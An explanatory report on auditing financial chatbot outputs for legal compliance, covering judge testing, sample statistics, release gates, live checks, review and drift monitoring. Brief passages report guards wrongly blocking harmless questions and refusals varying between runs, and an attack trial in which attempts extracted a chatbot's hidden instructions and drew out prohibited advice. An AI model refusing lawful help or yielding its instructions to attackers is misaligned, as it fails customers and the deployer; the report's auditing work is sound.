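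Arbel and Hoffman also ran what amounts to a rule-sensitivity test. Accuracy fell from 88 to 68 per cent when they gave the models only the contract's title, and to 60 per cent when they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side. They take the second drop as evidence that the predictions followed the text. The loss from withholding the contract came entirely from the rapper's agreement, where accuracy dropped almost to chance. On the other two contracts, the models did just as well without the text, using their general knowledge of such deals.

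The larger sample shows the same reliance on what is normal. The models were right 93.6 per cent of the time when the hidden clause matched the market or legal default, and 59.8 per cent when it departed from it. A model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual, so the split is approximate. All six models missed the same five contracts, each of which contained a clause that reversed a default.

This is strong evidence against the view that model interpretations are arbitrary. It doesn't resolve the problem in the Thai examination, because here the parties had agreed on a right answer. Arbel and Hoffman say that the experiment reveals little about terms on which the parties disagreed or deliberately stayed silent, and legislators often do both. The weaker result on unusual clauses also matters for audits, since many regulatory requirements are unusual. A judge guided by general expectations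 would probably pass the confectioner's claim about glucose, which is true but banned in EU food advertising.

### Testing a judge before the audit

An auditor can check most of this in advance with the judge, prompt and criteria planned for the audit. The judge should receive the full text of each criterion and be allowed to reason, since the published results depend heavily on both.

Crossed sets are the best test of whether the criterion affects the verdict. For the brokerage chatbot, the auditor could write one criterion that requires five years of returns in answers to retail investors and one year in answers to professionals, and a second that reverses the two figures. Under the first criterion, an answer that gives three years of returns fails for retail investors and passes for professionals. Under the second, the verdicts are reversed. The auditor should count only sets in which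 all four verdicts are right. The sensitivity score from the October study would be too high here, because it counts any change of verdict, even to the wrong one.

When a criterion contains no number, the auditor can usually write a variant that permits what the original forbids. Rules that run against common sense, such as the ban on the glucose claim, deserve extra cases. So do recently changed rules, with the old and new versions as the pair.

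To test the effect of wording, the auditor can ask the judge whether an answer meets the criterion and, in a separate run, whether the answer breaches it. If the judge returns yes both times, the verdicts contradict each other and an expert should decide the case. The auditor can also run the same prompt several times to see how much of the disagreement is random variation.

Ambiguous rules need a different check. Vernie and Grabmair's invented deletion rule, for example, has neither "and" nor "or" between its two conditions. The auditor can first give the judge the original text and see whether it answers "unclear" when only one condition is met. The auditor can then spell out each reading in turn, with "or" and with "and", and see whether the verdicts change accordingly. If they do, a lawyer can choose the reading and the judge can apply it. The Thai study did not test this, so the models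 might have graded strictly if the regulation had explicitly required it.

A judge may pass these tests for some criteria and fail them for others. Where it fails, its verdicts can still help decide which answers an expert reads first, but the auditor shouldn't report them as findings under that criterion. The auditor should repeat the tests whenever the judge's model or prompt changes, because a new version may be more accurate overall but less responsive to a particular rule.

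## What a sample of outputs can and cannot prove

Suppose an auditor puts 300 independent prompts to a brokerage firm's chatbot, and a perfect judge finds no violation in the answers. The true violation rate could still be well above zero. If it were 1 per cent, the chance of 300 lawful answers in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A higher rate would make a clean result even less likely, so 1 per cent is the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. For *n* answers without a violation, the general formula is:

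upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

In a system that writes 3,500 items a day, a violation rate of 1 per cent means about 35 violations a day. Showing that the rate is below a smaller limit takes far more testing.

| Upper bound | Clean answers needed | Violations still possible at 3,500 items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 35 a day |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3 or 4 a day |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | About one every three days |

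If the auditor finds violations, the true rate may be higher or lower than the rate in the sample. Six false titles in 200 answers give an estimate of 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.1 to 6.4 per cent.

The sample sizes in the table come from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), which covers tests that try to provoke harmful outputs. Kaur argues that a test with no failures is good evidence against common faults but poor evidence against rare ones. A system with a harm rate of 0.1 per cent would get through a test of 520 prompts without a failure 59 per cent of the time. Comparing two systems takes more prompts. An auditor needs about 3,700 for each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent. A deployer who finds five violations in 500 answers before a repair and two in 500 afterwards therefore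 has little evidence that the repair worked.

All these bounds apply only to prompts like the ones in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to each other as to the queries. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related problem for the US standards agency NIST. NIST's *New Report* explains that a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions differs from its accuracy on all similar questions. An auditor normally wants the second figure, which needs a wider interval.

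### One run per prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass one run and fail the next. If a prompt fails one time in ten, an auditor who runs it five times has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of seeing at least one failure, and needs 29 runs to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

Running many different prompts once each gives a fair estimate of the average violation rate, but the results are misleading about which prompts are safe or whether a particular fault is gone.

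Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, compared average success with success on every run, using 544 simple questions in 136 groups of four similar ones. They ran each question six times and calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four runs each. *FinancialAuditBench* and *One Success Isn't Reliability*, a test of business workflows, make the same comparison.

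| Test | Model | Average run correct | Every run correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly and colleagues, 16 runs per group | GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), 8 runs per task | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 18% |
| *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), 20 runs per task | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |

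None of these tests measures legal compliance, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had failed in a trial, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a brokerage chatbot would perform. The pattern of failures is more useful, because a deployer can examine and repair prompts that always fail. Failures scattered across all prompts are harder to trace, and a single clean rerun proves very little about them. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash perform almost identically on an average run, but Gemini solves some tasks every time, while Kimi solves none reliably. In Kelly and colleagues' test, about half the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong and half from questions it sometimes got wrong.

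Whether a model refuses a request can also vary between runs. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, with different random seeds and settings. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of the requests received more than one verdict. For one of the models, a single run agreed with the overall verdict 92.5 per cent of the time. Some verdicts changed even with the randomness set to zero, partly because the judge was inconsistent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and Larsen suggests that behaviour varies most when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. If the same is true of legal standards that are open to interpretation, auditors should repeat those test cases most often, using the same settings as the deployed system.

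### Similar prompts counted as independent

Repeated runs and reworded prompts add answers, but each adds less information than a new prompt. Suppose the 300 clean answers came from 30 prompts with ten runs each. If *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the usual approximation is:

effective sample = number of answers ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 answers give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 to about 1.9 per cent. With a correlation of 0.5, they give about as much as 55, and the bound is above 5 per cent. Kaur treats this formula as a rough guide and recommends using a statistical model of the dependence to calculate the interval in the final report.

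Auditors seem to learn more from rewording a prompt than from rerunning it. Among the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test, the correlation between failures on similar questions was only 0.09 to 0.20. In most groups of four similar questions with any failure, only one question produced failures, and the models passed the other three on every run.

The report also has to specify what the auditor counted. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic's documentation reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a harmful response. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, but Anthropic did not give the number of harmful responses. Readers could calculate the share of prompts that failed, but not the share of responses, which is closer to what users experience. In nine such documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with exact figures for both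 the failures and the total.

### Sampling by severity

A random sample of real traffic contains few answers on rare subjects, even if those answers can do the most harm. Suppose 90 per cent of the brokerage chatbot's answers concern accounts, 9 per cent describe funds and 1 per cent recommend an investment. A random sample of 300 answers would include about three recommendations. The auditor can instead draw a stratified sample, which means dividing the answers into groups and drawing a fixed number from each.

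| Subject | Share of traffic | Violations found | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 90% | 1 in 100 | 0.90 points |
| Fund descriptions | 9% | 4 in 100 | 0.36 points |
| Recommendations | 1% | 10 in 100 | 0.10 points |

The overall rate is the sum of the last column, 1.36 per cent. Dividing the 15 violations by 300 would give 5 per cent, which is far too high because the sample contains so many recommendations. The auditor should also report the groups separately, since the overall rate does not show that one recommendation in ten was unlawful. The drawback of this method is that the estimate for accounts, which has the most influence on the overall rate, now depends on 100 answers instead of about 270.

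### Correcting for the judge's errors

So far the judge has been perfect. Now suppose a model judge flags 640 of 8,000 answers, or 8 per cent. Its sensitivity, another name for recall, is 85 per cent, and its specificity, the share of compliant answers that it passes, is 95 per cent. The flags consist of real violations and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × violation rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − violation rate)

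Solving this for the violation rate gives:

violation rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 3.75%

This estimate implies 300 violations. The judge caught 255 of them but also flagged 385 compliant answers, so an auditor who reported the raw 8 per cent would give a figure more than twice the true rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this correction from a 1978 method for imperfect tests and adds a confidence interval. The interval is often wide because the auditor must estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from expert-labelled answers. If the experts labelled 100 violations and 100 compliant answers, the interval for the chatbot runs from 0 to about 8 per cent, despite the 8,000 answers. With 1,000 compliant answers and still 100 violations,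 it narrows to between 1.9 and 5.5 per cent. The compliant answers matter more here because they make up most of the traffic, so a small error in the estimated specificity affects thousands of verdicts. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot set first to decide how many of each kind to label.

The auditor should not take the known violations only from answers the judge has flagged, because the judge's sensitivity will then look perfect. The auditor also cannot assume that the judge makes the same errors on every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration across models without a justification, since a small remaining bias can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied models. The old and new versions of a chatbot may therefore need separate expert labels.

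### When violations are rare

If the true rate is 0.5 per cent, the 8,000 answers contain 40 violations. The same judge would catch 34 of them and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the 7,960 compliant answers, which is 398. Only 34 of its 432 flags, or about 8 per cent, would be right. At five minutes per answer, an expert would spend 36 hours reviewing the flags and would still miss the six violations the judge didn't flag.

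Raising the judge's specificity to 99.5 per cent would greatly reduce false alarms, to about 40, and nearly half of the flags would be right. Higher sensitivity would barely change the workload.

The correction formula is also unreliable when violations are rare. A judge with a specificity of 94.6 per cent would flag 432 of 8,000 answers even if none of them broke a rule. An error of just 0.4 percentage points in the estimated specificity can therefore hide all 40 violations, and few auditors will have the thousands of expert labels needed to rule out such an error.

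### Combining expert and model labels

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that starts with the judge's result on all answers and subtracts the judge's average error on a random sample that experts have also labelled. Suppose the judge flags 8 per cent of the 8,000 answers. In a random sample of 400, it flags 34 answers, but experts find 17 violations. The judge overstated the rate in this sample by (34 − 17) ÷ 400, or 4.25 percentage points, so the estimate for all the answers is 8 − 4.25 = 3.75 per cent.

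More labels do not always make an estimate more precise. The next table gives approximate 95 per cent margins of error for a true rate of 3.75 per cent, calculated from the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). The last row uses power tuning, a refinement that gives less weight to a poor judge, as described in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

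| Method, with 400 random expert labels | Judge with 85% sensitivity and 95% specificity | Judge with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±1.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±2.9 points | ±1.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.3 points | ±1.1 points |
| The same, with tuning | ±1.6 points | ±1.0 points |

With the weaker judge, an auditor would do better to ignore its 8,000 verdicts and use only the experts' 400 than to use either of the simpler methods. The correction formula can have an advantage when the labels come from an earlier audit. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the labelled answers differ from the tested ones in certain ways, such as by containing a larger share of violations, while prediction-powered inference can become biased.

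If the expert reads answers selected using the judges' verdicts, as in the earlier example of 2,000 answers, the estimated violation rate depends heavily on the answers that both judges passed. The expert found 3 violations in a sample of 150 of these, giving an estimate of about 35 among all 1,740. If the flagged and disputed answers contained another 65, the total would be about 100, or 5 per cent. But 3 in 150 is compatible with anything from 7 to 100 violations among the 1,740, so the overall rate could be between 3.6 and 8.2 per cent.

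Sometimes the deployer only needs to know whether the violation rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this that keeps the risk of wrongly approving a system at a chosen level, such as 5 per cent. If the limit is a 5 per cent violation rate, the weaker judge would flag 9 per cent of answers from a system exactly at the limit. The test subtracts a margin from that 9 per cent to account for the uncertainty in both samples. With the 8,000 judge labels and 400 expert labels above, the chatbot would pass only if the judge flagged less than about 7 per cent of its answers. The judge flagged 8 per cent, so the chatbot fails even though its estimated violation rate is 3.75 per cent.

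### How bank examiners use samples

Regulators also use samples, often small ones. Guidelines from the FFIEC (2017), a council of US financial regulators, set out how examiners check the data that lenders must report on mortgage applications. For a lender with 501 to 100,000 entries, examiners draw 79 at random and compare the first 35 with the loan files. They may stop there if no data field has more than one error. Otherwise they check the remaining 44, and the lender must correct any field with four or more errors in the 79 (5.1 per cent) throughout its data.

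This procedure is better understood as a quick way to decide where to look further. It cannot show that a lender's error rate is below 5 per cent, because a field with errors in exactly 5 per cent of entries would pass the first stage almost half the time. The threshold also does not define compliance. Examiners may order a lender to change its procedures to stop an error from recurring, even if the number of errors stays below the threshold. They may also draw separate samples from the reporting systems that seem riskiest.

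A chatbot's deployer has less guidance to follow. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk does not cover generative AI. Their own draft proposal for AI agents sets minimum requirements called floors. An agent that fails a safety floor cannot receive a reliability profile, however good its average performance. An output audit could adopt the same rule for its most serious criteria, so that a disclosure of another customer's data would block approval even if it was the only violation in 8,000 answers.

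### One unlawful answer is enough

Many legal rules have no acceptable violation rate. *UPC Magyarorszag* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a single wrong answer to a single customer. A cable television subscriber in Hungary asked UPC when his paid period ended so that he could cancel then. UPC told him 10 February 2011, but the correct date was 10 January. He cancelled for February, had to pay for the extra weeks and complained. The consumer authority fined UPC 25,000 forints, but a Budapest court set the fine aside, reasoning that one clerical error was not a commercial "practice".

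The Court of Justice disagreed, holding that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive sets no minimum number of incidents or affected consumers. It did not matter whether the error was intentional or whether the customer could have found the right date elsewhere, and the authority did not have to show separately that UPC had lacked professional diligence. The error still had to be capable of affecting the customer's decision, as this one was. The judgment predates chatbots, but a company whose chatbot gives one customer the wrong cancellation date would be in much the same position.

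No realistic sample can prove that a system will go a year without a violation. A system that writes 3,500 outputs a day writes almost 1.3 million a year. To have a 95 per cent chance of no violations in that year, its violation rate would have to be about one in 25 million. To establish that rate, the auditor would need to check around 75 million outputs and find no violations.

The violation rate can still affect the consequences. In the UPC case, the court accepted that national authorities could consider how often a practice occurred, the trader's intention and the harm when setting a penalty. Where liability depends on fault, evidence of testing may help to show reasonable care. In May 2025 a court in the US state of Georgia dismissed a defamation claim against OpenAI over a fabricated allegation in a ChatGPT answer. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against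 OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, the court found that OpenAI had exercised reasonable care, citing its efforts to reduce such errors and its repeated warnings to users. The plaintiff, Walters, argued that releasing a system known to make mistakes was negligent. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes the court's reply that this would amount to strict liability, or liability without fault.

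The decision in *Walters v. OpenAI* gives deployers only modest comfort. Tedone's *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (2026) explains that the claim failed on three independent grounds, including that a reasonable reader in the recipient's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) adds that Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done. A claimant with such evidence might do better, and the deployer's own audit reports could provide some of it if they showed a recurring violation that the deployer had not corrected.

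## Audits run by the deployer: release gates, live checks and re-testing

A deployer can audit its own chatbot before a new version goes live, before each answer reaches a customer, and whenever something in the system changes. It has the source documents, the model's instructions and the conversation records, which outsiders often lack. The brokerage chatbot's answer about the bond fund is a good test of these controls because it matched its sources perfectly but left out the fund's loss in 2022 and its lack of deposit insurance.

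### Tests that block a release

A release gate is a set of tests that runs automatically whenever engineers want to release a new version. If a required test fails, the version does not go live. Suppose the firm's test set includes the customer's question about moving $20,000 and requires the answer to mention differences in risk and insurance. The chatbot fails, the firm adds an instruction to cover both, and the next version passes.

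*Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (2026) describes a six-stage gate for models used in fraud and anti-money-laundering work. Investigators first settle the correct answers. Programs then check hard requirements, such as mandatory fields and citations, and score the outputs against reference answers. A panel of model judges applies a rubric that the investigators wrote. The deployer then releases the new version or goes back to the old one, and keeps monitoring after release.

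A release gate needs to be much stricter than a demonstration. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested six document tasks from regulated finance on four models in three set-ups, or 72 combinations. In 57 of them, the system got everything right on a single case in a single run, but only 32 met the conditions for production, which included 99 per cent accuracy across all cases and repeats, and identical results from identical inputs. Ahuja chose these conditions, so a firm might set different ones.

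The test set can also be wrong. One of Ahuja's answer keys treated a client as large enough for a regulatory category, although its figures were below every threshold. Two models failed for giving the right answer, and a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. All the automatic checks passed, and Ahuja found the error only because the result seemed implausible.

### Governance-as-Code

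*Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns Articles 8 to 15 of the EU AI Act, the technical duties for high-risk systems, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. Each criterion is a short program, and every run leaves a record citing the relevant article.

| Module | Criteria | Articles | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | 7 | 10, 11, 53 | The base model's developer has published a summary of its training data |
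| Risk registry | 8 | 9 | A change in the document collection leads to a new assessment |
| Robustness testing | 9 | 15 | The system resists enough attempts to make it break its rules |
| Output monitoring | 5 | 10, 13 | Answers do not vary with the customer's age or income |
| Oversight hooks | 7 | 14 | A person approves irreversible actions in advance |
| Audit logging | 7 | 12 | An assessor can search the log by article |

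The first two modules run before deployment, the next two determine whether a version may go live, and the last two run while the system is in use.

Article 15 requires "appropriate" robustness without giving a number, so the deployer has to declare one:

required pass rate = the higher of the floor and (documented baseline − tolerated decline)

If a chatbot's documented rate of resisting attacks is 95 per cent, the deployer tolerates a decline of 3 points and a published benchmark suggests a floor of 90 per cent, the required rate is 92 per cent. The program records all three inputs and their sources, so an assessor can dispute them. Companies that claim little in their documentation face an easier test, because their baseline is lower. Only the floor then limits how low the required rate can go, and the deployer picks the benchmark it comes from.

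To test for bias, the framework uses paired prompts that differ only in a detail such as the customer's age band or income. It measures eight features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something and how much they hedge. A system passes if no feature shows a statistically significant difference between groups. This makes the test easier to pass when the deployer runs fewer prompts, because a small sample is less likely to reveal a real difference.

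### Results from two companies

Paul and Nandy applied the framework to two systems that experts had also audited by hand. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that drew on 84,000 documents and answered 12,000 queries a day. The manual audit had confirmed eight problems, and the framework found all eight:

- The company had rebuilt the document index without reassessing the system.
- It had changed the prompt template three times without a compliance review.
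- It did not log the setting that controls randomness, so nobody could trace why identical questions received contradictory advice.
- Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers.
- Nobody had tested the chatbot against attacks. In a trial of 200, 23 per cent extracted its hidden instructions and 8 per cent drew out prohibited advice.
- Nobody had tested for bias. A trial with 500 queries found significant differences in three of the eight features.
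- A third of the training examples the company had added came from a contractor with no documented quality process.
- The risk register omitted an ability the model had gained from that training.

All eight are missing controls, and only three came with measurements of what the chatbot wrote. The framework is therefore partly an audit of outputs and partly one of internal processes.

The finding about human review also shows that a declared number must be defined. According to Paul and Nandy, 50 answers were far too few to detect a 5 per cent quality deviation with 95 per cent confidence. But if 5 per cent of answers were faulty, a random sample of 50 would include at least one faulty answer 92 per cent of the time, and a sample of 59 would do so 95 per cent of the time. The criterion must mean something stricter, perhaps estimating the fault rate to within 5 percentage points, which takes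 nearly 400 answers.

The chatbot audit took 18 hours of labour with the framework and 72 by hand. People spent 14 of the 18 hours reviewing failures the framework had flagged, so most of the saving came from collecting evidence automatically. The full set of tests adds about 45 minutes to each release.

The other system wrote 3,500 marketing items a day, and the framework again matched the manual audit, this time on all four findings. The items lacked the machine-readable mark that Article 50(2) requires for AI-generated content. Descriptions of beauty products varied with demographic details in the prompt, and the company had no record of what kinds of copy it had trained the model on. The fourth finding concerned the safety filter.

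### A filter that passed misleading claims

The filter blocked 99.2 per cent of overtly harmful outputs. When Paul and Nandy tested it with 150 claims that were technically true but deceptive, it let 34 per cent through. One such claim might be "This face cream contains no mercury", which is true of every lawful face cream in the EU but suggests an advantage over other brands. The sentence contains nothing abusive, dangerous or false for a harm filter to detect.

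This is the framework's most useful result for an output audit, because a company that knew only the first figure would think its marketing was almost fully protected. The 34 per cent is the share of planted claims that the filter missed, so it does not show how often the generator writes misleading text. If 1 per cent of the daily items were misleading, that would be 35 items, and about 12 of them would reach the public. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, and the result depends on which claims the researchers classed as deceptive.

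Paul and Nandy file this result under Article 15, which seems to be a mistake because they classify the generator as limited-risk, and Articles 8 to 15 apply only to high-risk systems. Of the four findings, only the missing mark concerns an AI Act duty that applies to this generator. The misleading claims matter more under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which the framework does not cover.

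The evidence for the framework as a whole is thin. Paul and Nandy tested their own tool on two systems and treated the manual audit as the truth. The tool matched all 12 of the audit's findings, which shows that it can find what experts find, but this comparison can't reveal violations that both missed. They don't report how many flags the reviewers rejected or how long the criteria and probes took to write. In a stronger test, outsiders would plant faults in a system and a separate team would run the tool without knowing what the faults were. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies compliance only with the criteria someone has encoded.

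### Checking each answer before the customer sees it

A release gate tests a limited set of questions, so a deployer may also want to check every answer live. For the bond fund, a program could require any comparison with a savings account to contain the word "insurance". But an answer could pass a keyword check like this and still play down the risk.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) examines this choice between code and a model judge. Code takes microseconds per check, while a judge takes seconds and costs money. If a rule depends on whether a conflict of interest is material, but the code only checks whether the text mentions a conflict, the program certifies compliance that nobody has assessed. Using a judge for simple checks wastes money. Models that sort rules between code and a judge make both errors, and the paper finds that the model with the fewest missed violations also leads to the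 highest bill.

Live checks also slow the chatbot down. Chatbots usually display an answer as they write it, but a judge that needs the whole answer delays it. Guo and colleagues' fact-checker takes a median of 2.4 seconds, and 3.8 seconds or more in the slowest 5 per cent of cases. A guard can be much faster. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of its checks took less than a tenth of a second, though the slowest 1 per cent exceeded that once requests reached 30 a second. A deployer could show the text at once and withdraw it if it fails the check, but the customer may already have read it, as a doctor could have read the advice that Llama-3 briefly displayed.

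Every live check will also block some lawful answers. If it wrongly blocks 5 per cent of them, a chatbot that gives 12,000 answers a day loses nearly 600. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a similar problem with guards that screen questions. These guards tend to reject harmless questions that contain sensitive terms. A customer who asks how to report a fraud might get no help. Blocking can even create a violation, for example if it stops a chatbot from telling a customer how to cancel a contract.

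The block rate does not show how many blocks were wrong. *Persona Guardrail* points out that a deployer needs labelled examples to estimate this, so someone has to read a sample of the blocked answers. Some apparent false alarms turn out to be right. A model in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) tended to flag too much, but it caught 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that human reviewers already knew about and found others they had missed.

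### Human review and approval by habit

Reading 12,000 answers a day at two minutes each would take 400 hours. Paul and Nandy therefore distinguish three kinds of oversight. A person approves irreversible actions in advance, reviews moderately risky ones within a set time, and samples the rest. The brokerage firm might require approval before the chatbot places an order, review its fund comparisons within a day, and sample its answers about account balances.

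The law may not allow this much freedom. FINRA's current rule normally requires a supervisor to approve a promotional answer before use if it reaches enough retail investors. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Proposes Amendments to Rule 2210* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FINRA asked for comments on a plan to modernise how firms supervise and review such communications.

Reviewers can save time if the system flags doubtful answers. Ahuja calculated how much output people would have to check to keep the remaining errors below 1 per cent. They would have to check everything from a plain system that gave no confidence rating. When the system cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share fell to 49 per cent, although errors exceeded the limit in 3 of 20 combinations. Having the system recheck its own work reduced the share only to 44 per cent, took 2.3 times as long as the plain system and did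 not detectably improve accuracy.

These savings may not carry over to chatbots. When models summarised real fund documents, their stated confidence was barely better than guessing at separating right claims from wrong ones, scoring 0.52 where guessing scores 0.5. A brokerage firm that reviewed only the less "confident" answers could easily skip the one about the bond fund, since every figure in it was correct.

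Reviewers may also start approving answers out of habit. *ComplianceNLP* (2026) describes a system that looks for gaps between new regulations and a financial institution's policies. Over four months, the share of its findings that analysts overrode fell from 11.4 to 6.1 per cent, while its precision rose from 88.2 to 92.4 per cent. Either a better system or less careful analysts could have produced this trend, because the paper's overall precision figure is the share of findings that analysts confirmed.

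A deployer can test for this by secretly adding known violations to the review queue. If reviewers catch 18 of 20 in the first month and 11 of 20 equally difficult ones in the sixth, they are probably paying less attention. The deployer could then shorten shifts or ask reviewers to record their own verdict before they see the model's.

### Logs that let someone reconstruct a decision

If the customer complains about the bond fund two months later, the firm has to find out what happened. It needs a record of her question, the exact answer, the passages the model received and the versions of the documents they came from. It also needs the model's version, settings and instructions, the result of any live check and the name of any reviewer. The firm can't rely on running the question again, because the model may answer differently.

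*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version number and a date with each passage so an auditor can tell which text the model received. FINRA's *GenAI* suggests that firms store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when.

Such a log contains whatever customers typed, including any details about their savings, illnesses or family troubles. Under the GDPR, the deployer needs a legal ground for keeping this data, may not keep it longer than necessary and must generally show customers their own data on request. *Persona Guardrail* keeps raw prompts and answers out of its routine metrics, which protects privacy, but the deployer could not explain the bond fund answer from those metrics alone. The deployer can give most staff the metrics and restrict access to the full text.

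Other rules set minimum retention periods. FINRA's *Communications with the Public* tells brokerage firms to retain chatbot sessions with investors, and SEC Rule 17a-4 generally requires firms to keep business communications for at least three years. The rules are less clear about internal use, such as an employee asking a model for a first draft. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) noted in July that neither the SEC nor FINRA had decided whether a prompt or its output counts as a record.

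Business Law Today's *AI Prompts and Responses* argues that FINRA's treatment of chatbot messages as communications supports treating prompts and outputs as records. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, think that firms almost certainly have to keep customer conversations, but that the need to keep internal outputs depends on how they are used. For instance, evidence of a compliance check may be a record, while a draft that someone edits and saves elsewhere may not be. This distinction seems sensible, and it means that the verdicts and reviewers' notes from an output audit may also be records.

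### How a rebuilt index changes the answers

Suppose the corrected chatbot has been running for three weeks when the firm updates its fact sheets and rebuilds the document index. The model and its instructions stay the same, but the answer about the bond fund again omits the warning.

*When Knowledge Changes* (2026) explains how such changes happen. The system splits documents into short passages called chunks. It ranks them by their similarity to the customer's question, much as Capital One's system ranked its requirements, and gives the model only the top few. New documents can push an old chunk out of that selection. A new layout can also separate the table of returns from the paragraph about risk, so the model receives only the table.

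Using the same 500 questions, Paul and Nandy found that the advisory chatbot's hallucination rate rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent over three rebuilds. Ning (2026), in *Same Agent, Different Answers*, studied the effect in a controlled experiment. The system answered 400 general-knowledge questions twice with a small index and twice with one seven times as large. Ning kept the model, prompt and number of retrieved documents the same.

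Two answers from the same index differed in meaning 10.9 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent for answers from different indexes. The larger index therefore added about 10 percentage points of disagreement to the model's ordinary variation. On 40 questions, the two answers from each index agreed with each other but contradicted the two from the other index. The answer to one question about Darth Vader's ship changed from the *Devastator* to the *Executor*.

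Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, partly because gains and losses cancelled out. In 35 of the 40 reversals, none of the four answers matched the reference, so these reversals could not affect the accuracy score. A deployer that tracks only an overall score after a rebuild could miss most of the reversals.

A sevenfold expansion is more drastic than a routine update, and on a second set of questions only 5 of 200 answers reversed. Ning also notes that a changed answer can be an improvement. Auditors of outputs should run each question at least twice on each index, old and new, hide from the judge which index produced which answer, and have a person read the important reversals.

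The judge has to stay the same during this comparison. *Re:CAP* (2026), a paper on monitoring document retrieval, warns that upgrading the judge or the model that writes the test questions shifts every measurement. The deployer then has to rerun the old sample to get a new baseline.

### Events that trigger a new audit

Paul and Nandy monitor five signs of drift, meaning a change in the system's outputs after the audit.

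| Signal | How the deployer detects it |
|---|---|
| The answers shift in meaning | A program compares their overall distribution over the last 24 hours |
| The documents change | A hash, a short code calculated from their contents, no longer matches |
| The prompt template changes | The version history shows an edit |
| An adapter, a small trained addition to the model, changes | The system detects a different adapter |
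| The model shows a new ability | Monthly tests look for one |

The response depends on how serious the signal is. The mildest signals trigger automatic robustness tests within four hours, and the next level adds human review within 48 hours. A new ability requires a full reassessment.

The hash would detect the brokerage firm's rebuild, but it cannot distinguish a corrected typo from a missing risk sheet. The repeated tests would catch the bond fund answer only if they included that question and its legal criteria. A test of resistance to attacks would not catch it. The list also has no signal for a customer complaint or a rule change, such as the FDA's new guidance in January 2026.

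### ETSI's specification for continuous auditing

ETSI, a European standards organisation, published a more general procedure, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008), in January 2026. It begins with a list of the requirements that apply to a system. The company translates these into risks, measurable requirements, metrics and measurement methods, and stores the result in a file that software can read. Programs then collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds and produce a report. If the results miss a threshold, the system's conformity status has to change or lapse.

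Planned events, such as a scheduled review or a system update, can start a new cycle, and so can unexpected ones, such as a security anomaly or a drop in performance. The company must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, specify how often it will test and how long it will keep the evidence, and document the uncertainty in its measurements. If the testing tool contains AI, the company must document that tool's uncertainty too.

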